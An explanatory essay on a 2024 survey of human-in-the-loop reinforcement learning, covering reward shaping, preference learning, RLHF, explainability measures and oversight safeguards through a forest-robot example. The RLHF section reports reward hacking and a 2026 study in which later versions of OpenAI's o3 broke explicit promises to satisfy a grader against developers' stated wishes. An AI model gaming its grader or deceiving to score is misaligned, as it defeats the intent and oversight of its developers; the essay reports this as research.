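# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: the 2024 survey and position paper by Retzlaff, Holzinger and colleagues

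## What the paper argues and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that lead to the highest total score in the long run. RL helped produce the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, and is one stage in training chatbots such as ChatGPT. A system is human-in-the-loop (HITL) when people take part in building, training, testing or using it.

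*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) is a 57-page article on how these two ideas meet, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2024. It surveys methods for making RL agents explainable and argues that researchers are wrong to treat RL as something an agent does alone. It reports no experiments of its own. Four of the ten authors, including Carl Orge Retzlaff and Andreas Holzinger, work at the Human-Centered AI Lab of the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna. Five work at the University of Alberta or the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), including Matthew E. Taylor, who had published much the same argument a year earlier. The tenth, Christabel Wayllace, works at New Mexico State University.

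The paper argues that RL "is fundamentally a Human-in-the-Loop paradigm" and that explainability is critical if RL is to succeed in the real world.

### A robot in a forest

The authors use one example throughout the article: a robot that must drive to a given spot in a forest. It may have a task on the way, such as identifying tree species. It must handle difficult ground or find another route, and it will meet its operator and perhaps a bystander. Forestry is a suitable example because the robot makes a series of decisions in changing surroundings, and because robots that do well in simulated forests have seldom been used in real ones.

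Before any learning starts, a specialist writes the task down as a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of an RL problem. It lists the states the robot can be in (its position, say, and the slope ahead) and the actions open to it. It also contains a reward function, the rule that gives the robot a number for how good each outcome is. The robot's own rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Training is a search for the policy with the largest discounted sum of future rewards:

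G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Retzlaff and colleagues give no reward values for the robot, so the ones here are invented. Reaching the target earns 10, every other step earns −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A short route over a muddy bank takes three steps and has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A dry detour takes five steps and returns about 3.1, so the best policy crosses the mud. If the specialist worries about the robot getting stuck and changes the reward for the muddy second step to −5, the short route's return drops to 2.6. The best policy then takes the detour, even though the forest and the learning algorithm are the same.

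The robot cannot calculate this sum in advance because it does not yet know where the routes lead. It has to try them, and it must keep deciding whether to repeat what has worked or test something new. Real trials are slow and expensive, so engineers mostly train in simulation. But every simulation leaves something out, and a policy that relied on the simplified version can fail outdoors, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

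### Explaining a policy

The authors use "explainability" for methods that actively show which factors mattered to a model's decision. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, meaning that a person can follow how it mathematically turns inputs into outputs. If the robot's policy were a short decision tree ("if the bank is steep, go round"), an engineer could read it. An engineer can't read a neural network this way, so someone has to add a method that generates explanations, for instance by highlighting the part of the camera image that made the robot turn. A display of the path the robot is about to take gives no reasons, and the authors class it as interpretability. They admit that the literature uses the two words loosely.

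The thesis about explainability depends on the thesis that people have work to do at every stage of an agent's life cycle. If they do, they need some understanding of what the agent has learned. A developer needs it to find bugs, and a forester needs it to judge whether the robot's behavior is sensible.

### Four phases and three kinds of user

Retzlaff and colleagues divide that life into four phases. In *development*, specialists define the problem and choose the algorithm. In *learning*, the agent trains, possibly with a person who gives feedback or forbids certain actions. In *evaluation*, technical staff look for glitches, people who know forests judge whether the behaviour makes sense, and together they decide if the robot is ready. In *deployment*, the robot works alongside its users, while the developers decide whether it should go on learning, keep a fixed policy, or retrain when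 conditions change.

The sequence loops back to earlier steps, mostly after evaluation. A robot that copes with one kind of forest but fails in another may need more training. If the robot has found a way to collect reward without doing its job, the team returns to the problem definition.

The authors built the scheme from existing life cycles for software and machine learning. They started with the stages described by Ragunath and colleagues (requirements, design, implementation, testing) and Nascimento and colleagues (understanding the problem, data handling, model building, monitoring). They dropped requirements and data handling, added a training stage from the machine-learning workflow of Amershi and colleagues, and merged deployment with monitoring. Leaving out requirements is odd, because the authors hold that people shape RL from the beginning, and the requirements stage is where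 someone decides whether to use an agent for a problem at all. Some of the requirements work does reappear under development.

Three kinds of user take part in these phases. The machine-learning specialist can build and interpret models. The domain expert knows the field of use, here forestry, and has authority in it, but lacks the technical background to understand the model fully. The end-user buys and operates the finished product, and also knows the field, but not well enough to certify that a policy is correct. Development mainly involves specialists, learning and evaluation involve both specialists and domain experts, and deployment mainly involves end-users.

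### Is reinforcement learning always human-in-the-loop?

The claim about people has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people always define the problem and decide whether to use the result. On the strong reading, they should also guide the learning itself through demonstrations, advice or ratings. Retzlaff and colleagues use both. They call RL human-in-the-loop (HITL) even where the agent ends up performing its task autonomously, which fits the weak reading. But they also write that RL has succeeded "even without HITL" in drug discovery and in steering balloons through the stratosphere, which makes sense only if HITL means human help during training.

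The forerunner, Taylor's *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (2023), is clearer on this point. It splits an RL project into five steps: identifying a problem, formulating it, learning, deciding to deploy, and maintenance. It then divides the learning step in two. Step 3 covers the decisions that people cannot avoid, such as whether to build a simulator and which algorithm to run, while Step 3′ covers the help that people could give to make the agent learn faster. Taylor is arguing against *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper in which David Silver, Richard Sutton and two co-authors proposed that maximising reward could by itself give rise to most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Taylor replies that the reward function has to come from somewhere, and that at present it comes from a person. Taylor's tone was milder in 2018, when *Improving Reinforcement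 Learning with Human Input* treated human help as something to use "when available".

Go is a counterexample to the strong reading. Earlier versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games between people. DeepMind (2017) then presented AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, without human guidance. Its neural network learned to predict the winner and the moves that the program's own search would select. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better games to learn from. AlphaGo Zero outplayed every version that had trained on human games.

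It is unclear how much that proves. Taylor had explicitly excluded board games and Atari on the ground that nothing in the real world depends on them. People also supplied the rules of Go, which settle who has won, and there are no equivalent rules for a forest.

Language models are a harder case, because mathematics and programming are real work. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a *Nature* paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without showing it any human examples of worked reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final result with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and added a reward for laying the answer out correctly. The algorithm then scored each answer relative to its group:

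Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all follow the format, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues credit hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computing power, and say that large-scale human annotation was not the key. The approach spread quickly, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all of that year's RL work on language models might have been influenced by it.

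No person demonstrated or rated anything during the RL itself. People did choose the questions, write the checker and decide what counted as correct, and the model had learned from a large amount of text before RL began. These facts are the usual reply, but they support only the weak reading.

DeepSeek's next step supports the strong reading better. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, adding thousands of conversational examples and, later, rewards for helpfulness and safety. The finished model scored 79.8% on the AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of which answers users would prefer, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. An intermediate model, trained on the conversational examples but not yet put through the later stages, scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute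 to the small number of examples. So guidance towards human tastes helped a great deal when the goal was to suit people, but little on problems with a checkable answer.

Even there, people were involved only indirectly. According to DeepSeek-AI's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than human raters, judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used for the helpfulness reward. The team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

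Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use such results to argue generally against the strong reading. They write that when an expert rates an agent's proposed action, the rating reflects what the expert expects, so the agent can never discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor, or resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Sutton co-wrote the textbook that Retzlaff and colleagues cite for their account of RL. He also presented the essay's ideas at the conference of Amii, the institute to which three of the survey's ten authors belong, and a recording is available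 in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

The essay allows more human involvement than its slogan suggests. Silver and Sutton let the user set the goal, and let the user's satisfaction adjust how the reward function combines its signals. A person may also report whether a cake tasted good, since that is a consequence and not a forecast. They also accept that the agents which mastered games never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards, which is close to Taylor's reason for excluding games. The remaining dispute is over whether people should judge the agent's actions before the results are known. Where an easy and trustworthy check exists, the evidence supports Silver and Sutton. Nobody has such a check for everything that matters when a robot works among trees and bystanders, and there the strong reading is still plausible as a claim about what works,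 though not about what RL fundamentally is.

The weak reading is easy to defend but may be trivial, because people also choose the data, the labels and the measure of success when a model learns from labelled examples. Taylor writes that RL is human-in-the-loop "like most machine learning", and Retzlaff and colleagues call human involvement critical for machine learning as a whole. They single out RL because it lets people add input and oversight while the agent learns. That is an argument for guiding the agent, so it supports the strong reading but doesn't show how the weak one sets RL apart from other machine learning.

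A better argument starts from the reward function. An RL agent gathers its own experience and will seek out whatever earns reward, including things its designers never imagined. Taylor mentions a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that kept collecting reward in a loop and never completed its task. A badly chosen reward can distort the entire policy, as happened with the muddy bank, whereas a wrong label usually spoils only one example. This is a difference of degree, though. Retzlaff and colleagues cite an image model that had no reward function but still learned to detect a hospital's marker on X-rays instead of the signs of pneumonia.

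The weak reading is still useful in practice because it directs attention to work that RL research tends to take for granted. In a workshop paper, Mathewson, of Google DeepMind, starts from the same fact, that people program most reward signals by hand, and treats it as an obstacle because RL will not work in the real world if every new environment needs its own hand-made reward. Taylor wants researchers to study how to get the knowledge needed to design rewards from experts, while Silver and Sutton want the reward to adapt with a little feedback from the user. Both approaches need somebody to notice when the reward is wrong. Silver and Sutton concede that their agents would give people fewer chances to step in and might be harder to interpret, which makes the thesis about explainability more pressing even if people do less of the teaching.

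## How human feedback enters the learning

Retzlaff and colleagues describe several ways for a person to steer an agent while it trains. These methods differ in what the person supplies and which part of the learning algorithm that input changes. To compare them, suppose the forest robot meets a fallen trunk. It can climb over the trunk or go round, and a forester who is watching wants it to go round. All the numbers in this example are invented.

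### Rewards

The simplest feedback the forester can give is to press a "good" or "bad" button after each move. From these presses alone, TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, learns to predict the signal the forester would give for any action in any situation. The robot then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the prediction is +0.7 for going round and −0.4 for climbing, it goes round.

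TAMER assumes the trainer has already taken an action's long-term consequences into account, so it doesn't add up future rewards as ordinary RL does (Karalus and Lindner, 2021, *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*). This makes learning fast because the robot doesn't have to work out which earlier moves led to a later success. But if a forester presses "bad" because the first step of the detour leads away from the target, the robot learns to climb instead. A rival method, COACH, treats the signal as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, so "good" means "better than what you usually do". Karalus and Lindner consider it an open question which assumption suits people better.

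If the task already has a reward function, a person can add bonuses for progress, which is known as reward shaping. A careless bonus is dangerous. If the robot earns 3.6 points each time it reaches the end of the trunk, it may drive back and forth to collect them. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the move, s′ the one after it, γ the discount factor, and Φ the designer's score for how promising a situation looks. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 4 at the end of the trunk and 0 everywhere else, reaching the end earns 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. The next step earns 0 − 4 = −4, or −3.6 after discounting. The two cancel out, so the detour's total return and the best policy stay the same. The robot can still learn faster, because the 3.6 comes immediately after a good move. A badly chosen Φ slows learning but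 doesn't change the best policy either.

### The policy

Policy shaping uses the same button presses as evidence about which action is right. Shane Griffith and colleagues, who proposed it in 2013, calculate the probability that an action is right as

P = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

where C is the trainer's reliability, meaning the share of signals that are correct, and d is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. Say the forester is right 80% of the time, and has approved of going round three times and disapproved once. Then d = 2 and P = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. With C at 0.6, P would be only 0.69, and with C at 0.5 the signals would be worthless.

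The algorithm then multiplies this probability by the agent's own estimate. If the robot's experience so far gives climbing a 70% chance of being right, and only one of the two moves can be right, combining that estimate with the forester's four signals gives going round an 87% chance.

The formula treats every signal as independent. Ten approvals raise P above 0.99999 even if all ten rest on the same mistake, such as not knowing about a bog behind the trunk.

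The formula also gives approval and disapproval equal weight, although Retzlaff and colleagues say, without citing evidence, that trainers tend to praise more than they criticise. Suppose a forester approves of 95% of right moves but also of 60% of wrong ones, so that their disapproval is much stronger evidence than their approval. If both moves seemed equally likely to be right at first, three approvals and one disapproval of going round leave only a 33% chance that it is right. The formula, using the forester's average reliability of 0.675, gives 81%.

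In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) showed that trainers give feedback in different ways, whereas earlier algorithms assumed that everyone did it alike. Some trainers use silence to mean what others express with a reward or a punishment.

### Exploration

A person can also forbid actions. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a program between the agent and the world. When the agent picks a forbidden action, the program blocks it, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a large penalty. The agent learns to avoid the action without facing the real consequences. The method works with any learning algorithm, because it changes only what goes into and out of the agent.

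A mistaken ban could rule out the best action. Abel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the adviser's estimate of each action's value is never off by more than a known amount β, and the program forbids only actions that look more than 2β worse than the best-looking one. If the forester's estimates are 6 for going round, 4.5 for waiting and 1 for climbing, and β = 1, the program forbids climbing, because 1 is below 6 − 2, but allows waiting. Any single action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best, but these losses can add up over a long drive.

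Abel and colleagues tested the idea with a program in place of the human adviser. In a simple game of catch with a speed limit, an agent without protection eventually learned to keep to the limit, but its total score over 400,000 actions was about five times worse than the protected agent's. In the real world, a person might have to watch for a very long time before a classifier could take over. Blocking only the last action before an accident may also be too late, for example when a heavy robot is already sliding down a bank.

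### Values and demonstrations

Many agents store an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and a person can change these estimates directly. This is closely related to reward shaping. Abel and colleagues note that for Q-learning, a common algorithm that learns such estimates, Ng's bonus can have the same effect as starting from different estimates.

People more often influence the algorithm's value estimates by demonstrating a task. For example, a forester drives the robot round a tree trunk by remote control, and the algorithm raises its estimates for the actions taken. Retzlaff and colleagues report that demonstration has worked particularly well for robot tasks that people can easily show, such as pushing and sliding objects.

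In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list the weaknesses of inferring a reward function from demonstrations. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, good demonstrations aren't always available, and the agent struggles to do better than its teacher. People also often don't demonstrate what they would want from a machine. Drivers, for example, want an autonomous car to take fewer risks than they do.

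Another problem with simply copying a human is that the demonstrations may not show how to recover from mistakes. The forester's detour, for example, doesn't show what to do once the robot has a wheel stuck under a branch. HIL-SERL, a system that Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 2024, addresses this with human corrections. It starts with some demonstrations, then lets a real robot practise while an operator watches and takes over when things go wrong. The algorithm learns from both the corrections and the robot's own attempts, so the human help covers the situations that the robot's mistakes lead to. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success on tasks such as fitting computer parts after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, with about twice the success rate of imitation learning on average.

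This is good evidence for the strong version of the survey's thesis. The robot was also not limited to its operator's skill, because it kept optimising a reward for success. However, success is harder to check in a forest.

### Preferences and RLHF

Sometimes a person can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the task, but can still tell which of two attempts is better. Paul Christiano and colleagues turned such choices into a reward function in 2017. The trainer watches two short clips, A and B, and picks one. A neural network, the reward model, predicts a reward for every step, and the sums over the two clips, R_A and R_B, give the probability that the trainer prefers A:

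P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

In clip A the robot goes round the trunk, and in clip B it climbs over it. If the predicted rewards currently sum to 3 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the forester picks A is 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the forester's actual choice. This loss is 0.13 if the forester picks A and 2.13 if the forester picks B, so a surprising answer changes the model much more. An ordinary RL algorithm then trains the robot on the predicted rewards. The reward model can score any number of moves that nobody has watched, and in the 2017 experiments people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

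The clips must show behavior worth comparing. An untrained robot mostly flails, so Retzlaff and colleagues recommend training it until it has at least two meaningful ways of moving before people compare its clips.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, applies the same idea to language, with two answers in place of two clips. Retzlaff and colleagues use ChatGPT as a leading example of what human involvement can achieve but explain little of how the method works. Kaufmann and colleagues, who updated their own survey after the 2024 paper came out, describe that paper as more abstract than theirs and "not covering RLHF in detail". The description is fair, and the lack of detail matters because RLHF is the form of human feedback that most AI users have encountered.

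In RLHF, an agent may learn what its grader rewards instead of how to do its task. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent could exploit errors in human judgment, or influence people to give feedback that is easier to satisfy. Testing for this is difficult because an agent optimizing for the grader's approval and an agent optimizing for the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work.

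In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

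| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, against its developers' stated wishes. The grader was automated, so the experiment doesn't test human raters directly. But a reward model built from human preferences is also a grader, and an agent trained on it has the same incentive to follow it. Collecting more judgments of the same kind would not help much, since a model that correctly predicts what the judge will favor will score well on those too.

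### Advice from someone who is often wrong

It can be a mistake for an agent to ignore a person whose decisions are worse than its own, because the person may see something that the agent can't. Retzlaff and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim that shows this.

Suppose that climbing the trunk is right only if the wood is sound and the ground behind it is firm, and that each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The robot can measure the ground but cannot judge the wood. It goes round when the ground is soft and guesses when the ground is firm, so it is right 75% of the time. The forester judges the wood correctly nine times out of ten but ignores the ground, and so gives the right advice only 70% of the time. If the robot goes round when the ground is soft and otherwise follows the forester's advice, it is right 95% of the time.

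The robot should treat the advice as evidence of what the forester has seen, without obeying it blindly or discarding it. It needs experience with that particular adviser to learn when the advice is useful.

A page later, Retzlaff and colleagues describe nearly the same result, including the imperfect adviser and the agent that adjusts the advice, but credit it to a 2009 work by Judea Pearl, who developed the causal models this kind of analysis depends on. The description fits Zhang and Bareinboim's work much better, so the credit is probably a mistake.

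### Adding explanations to feedback

By pressing a button, a person can tell a robot that it made a mistake but not what the mistake was. Retzlaff and colleagues cite four studies in which either the person or the agent communicates more than that. Two of these studies relied mainly or entirely on simulated trainers.

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had the trainer mark the parts of the image that mattered. A forester, for example, would press "bad" and draw a box round the trunk. The algorithm then blurred the rest of the image in several ways and trained the agent to give each action the same value in the blurred versions as in the original. With a simulated trainer, the agent needed about 35% fewer samples in a taxi game and in Pong, and over 30% fewer in the driving game Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge it did no better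 than with plain feedback.

Guan and colleagues used human trainers only in Enduro, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of training in each. The trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgments when they explained them and 2,405 when they did not, and the agent that received explanations learned better. Explaining a judgment took little extra work because software had already outlined the cars and lanes, and the trainers only had to remove the irrelevant outlines. A forest robot would need similar software to outline trunks and mud.

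Karalus and Lindner added counterfactuals to TAMER and tested them on three simple simulated tasks, with 25 random starts each and only simulated trainers. After a bad move, such as a robot trying to climb a thick trunk, the trainer could name a better action ("going round would have been right") or a situation in which the same action would have been good ("climbing would have been right if the trunk were thinner"). Naming a better action clearly sped up learning. Naming a better situation had mixed results, and did worse than plain TAMER when they made the feedback less reliable. The difference makes sense, because the robot can use a better action the next time it meets a trunk but can't change the trunk's thickness.

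Retzlaff and colleagues describe only the second, weaker kind when they report "significant improvements in convergence speed". Karalus and Lindner checked whether the benefit came only from extra data, and found that correct but unrelated examples helped less. They did not measure how tiring it would be for a person to think up counterfactuals.

In the other two studies the agent gives the person information, and real people did the training. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, had 60 people train a virtual dog that moved more slowly when it was unsure. They measured its uncertainty by entropy:

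H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability that each action is the best one. When the robot at the trunk is torn equally between two moves, H is 0.69. After the forester's feedback has brought the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, it is 0.23. If the time per step rises in proportion to H from a minimum of 0.5 seconds, reaching 2 seconds at H = 1, the robot takes about 1.5 seconds in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The trainer gets more time to react exactly where a reaction is most useful. The adaptive dog beat dogs with fixed speeds on several measures, and according to GeekWire's *Virtual robot dog software*, it had the best overall results for accuracy and training time. A slow dog gives no reasons, so this is an explanation only in a loose sense, but it costs the trainer almost no effort to understand.

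*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) examines the questions a robot asks when it learns from preferences. Suppose the forest robot has already learned to go round the trunk but not how far from it to stay. The most informative question may compare a wide detour with a climb, because the two differ so much in distance. The forester would then wrongly conclude that the robot still hasn't learned whether to climb. Habibian and colleagues therefore had the robot choose questions based on both how much the answer would teach it and how accurately the question would show the person what it had learned.

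Ten people who trained a real robot arm with both types of question found the new ones easier and more revealing. Their ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly between the two types (p = 0.233), though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

The practical benefit appeared in a second study, where ten other participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six when the robot asked revealing questions, but with purely informative ones they never felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve. In another task, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, and people noticed the gap only when the robot asked revealing questions.

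## What explanations and oversight must provide in each phase

Retzlaff and colleagues set different requirements for explanations in each of their four phases, because a developer looking for a bug can spend an hour on one explanation, while an operator walking beside the forest robot has a second or two. They judge explanations by four measures.

### Four measures

The measures come from *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022). Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Relevancy is how much insight the explanation gives a particular audience. Cognitive load is the mental effort needed to understand it, and performance is how well the agent does its task.

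One test of fidelity removes the model's inputs one at a time and compares each removal's effect with the importance the explanation gave that input. Suppose the robot went round a trunk, and the explanation gives the trunk's thickness an importance of 0.6, the slope 0.3 and the light 0.1. (These numbers, like the others about the robot, are invented.) If removing each input weakens the robot's preference for going round by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the correlation between importance and effect is 0.997, and the explanation passes. If the effects are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation is −0.95, and the explanation fails because the robot was mostly reacting to the light. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar test for whole tasks, in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent does.

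When a simple model, such as a decision tree, stands in for a neural network, a second test measures the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. This average can hide a rare but dangerous disagreement. Milani and colleagues warn that the simple model learns only from the situations in its training examples and may not handle new ones.

Retzlaff and colleagues also suggest running the model on artificial data with known correct answers. As they describe it, this checks the robot's decisions, not the explanation, since an explanation can be faithful to a bad decision.

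Retzlaff and colleagues propose measuring relevancy by asking users, and cognitive load by the size of the explanation (such as the number of features or the length of a path through a decision tree) and how much its parts overlap. They define performance as the agent's success but measure it as the time needed to produce an explanation, in milliseconds. A robot can explain itself instantly and still fail at its task, so anyone using the scheme has to track the two separately.

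### What each phase requires

| Phase | Who decides what | What explanations must be like | Suitable methods | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Specialists choose the reward, algorithm and model | Comparable between versions; quick for a first look, detailed for a close one | Decision trees, causal models, counterfactuals, questions about the policy | Fidelity |
| Learning | Domain experts give feedback and judge whether training is working | Fast and in the expert's own language | Counterfactuals, text, saliency maps | Fidelity, relevancy, performance |
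| Evaluation | Domain experts and specialists judge whether the agent is ready | Able to summarise a large model and show what training changed | Policy summaries, graphs | Fidelity, relevancy, cognitive load |
| Deployment | End-users decide where and how to use the agent | Immediate, short and unobtrusive | Saliency maps, boxes round objects, short texts, lights and sounds | All four |

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a decision. The agent can also generate counterfactual explanations, such as that it would have climbed a thinner trunk. Policy querying lets a developer ask a general question, such as "When do you stop?", and get a summary of the conditions under which the agent stops.

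Retzlaff, Holzinger and colleagues prefer simpler explanation methods during development because of their low overhead. They want two-way explanations from the learning phase on, when domain experts join in, so that the user can ask a further question or correct the agent, and the agent can update its explanation. For example, a forester who sees that the robot has mistaken a shadow for a ditch should be able to correct it. The researchers acknowledge that two-way methods are still at an early stage and won't always be worth the added complexity.

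Deployment is the most demanding phase because explanations must be both true and useful while the robot has limited computing power and the reader is busy with something else. Retzlaff and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car's explanation arrives several seconds late, the moment to intervene has passed. They also want users to be able to switch explanations off, citing a 2013 study by Fraser Anderson and Walter Bischof in which guides that helped beginners could harm later performance. They found few methods that meet these demands, and most of the real-time systems they describe explain data or software rather than robots. For the forest robot, they recommend simple signals, such as visual cues that show what it is about to do, and a display of what it perceives.

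In the section on evaluation, Retzlaff and colleagues write that errors in the model's architecture should be found and fixed in deployment, which would mean putting a robot into the forest before its faulty design was fixed. Elsewhere they assign fundamental errors to development, where specialists choose the architecture. They probably confused the two words, because their conclusion also describes "the deployment phase" twice, and the first should be "the development phase".

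### Safeguards

The main human safeguard before release is the decision on whether the robot is ready. The team should try the robot in different forests and make deliberate mistakes, such as sending it to a place it can't reach. Who makes the final decision is less clear, because the paper gives it to developers and project owners in one sentence, to the domain expert in the next, and later to all three. It doesn't explain what happens if the forester, who is the domain expert, says no and the project owner says yes.

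A shield keeps the agent within limits people set in advance, both in training and in use. If the slope limit is 25 degrees, the shield stops the robot from driving up a 30-degree bank, however much reward the robot expects. The shield resembles the program that blocked forbidden actions in Abel and colleagues' experiments. It works without explanations or an alert operator, but it protects only against dangers that somebody anticipated and the robot can measure.

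Retzlaff, Holzinger and colleagues also propose a warning light, like those in cars, that comes on when the agent's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the light comes on for 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. That makes 16 real warnings and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the warnings are real.

Such a light would still be useful, because one decision in 50 is wrong overall, but only about one in 234 is wrong when the light stays off. However, an operator who finds three false alarms for every real one may stop checking. Improving the robot makes this worse. If only 2 decisions in 1,000 are wrong and the light is as accurate as before, about 3% of the warnings are real. Engineers could raise the threshold for a warning, but a light that flags only 1% of the correct decisions might catch only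 half of the wrong ones.

The four errors that the light misses may also be the worst ones, because the robot made them with high confidence. The light alone also doesn't stop the robot. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may detect high uncertainty and continue anyway, unless its designers built in a way to hand over control. The forest robot should therefore slow down or stop when the light comes on.

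When the robot starts up, Retzlaff, Holzinger and colleagues want the operator to run through a short list of checks, as in a car. These checks could reveal a camera covered in mud, but not a policy that fails in snow. During use, the operator should be able to take over, and the agent should learn from the correction, much as HIL-SERL does in training. To intervene, the operator has to notice the mistake in time. So explanations matter most for deciding whether the agent is ready and for interventions, and we should look there for evidence that they help.

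### Do explanations improve oversight?

Asking people what an agent will do next is one way to test whether they understand it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such tests. It also suggests asking about the agent's next few actions or its immediate goal, because people cannot review an explanation for each of a thousand steps.

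*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used this method with 120 people and an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II. The explanations came from a graph of how each action affects the game. For example, the explanation for why the agent had not built barracks was that supply depots were more desirable for its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. Participants watched five clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

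| Explanation (30 people each) | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than none, but the more detailed ones were not. People who received the causal explanations made better predictions but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. Their trust in the agent did not rise significantly either, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. Retzlaff and colleagues, however, credit a 2020 paper by the same group with showing that causal explanations increase trust. If they mean this study, which appeared in conference proceedings that year, they have misreported it.

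The method also requires a person to draw the causal graph before the agent can learn the strength of each link. That was manageable for a simplified game with nine variables and four actions, but a forest has many more.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared two kinds of explanation in a simple strategy game. Their 124 participants, none of them computer science students, saw saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. The bars split the agent's expected reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. Each participant predicted the agent's choice at 14 points in the game and described at the end how it made decisions.

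People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The reward bars also showed that the agent had wrongly learned to expect penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked enemies. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. A developer would want to find this kind of error before deployment.

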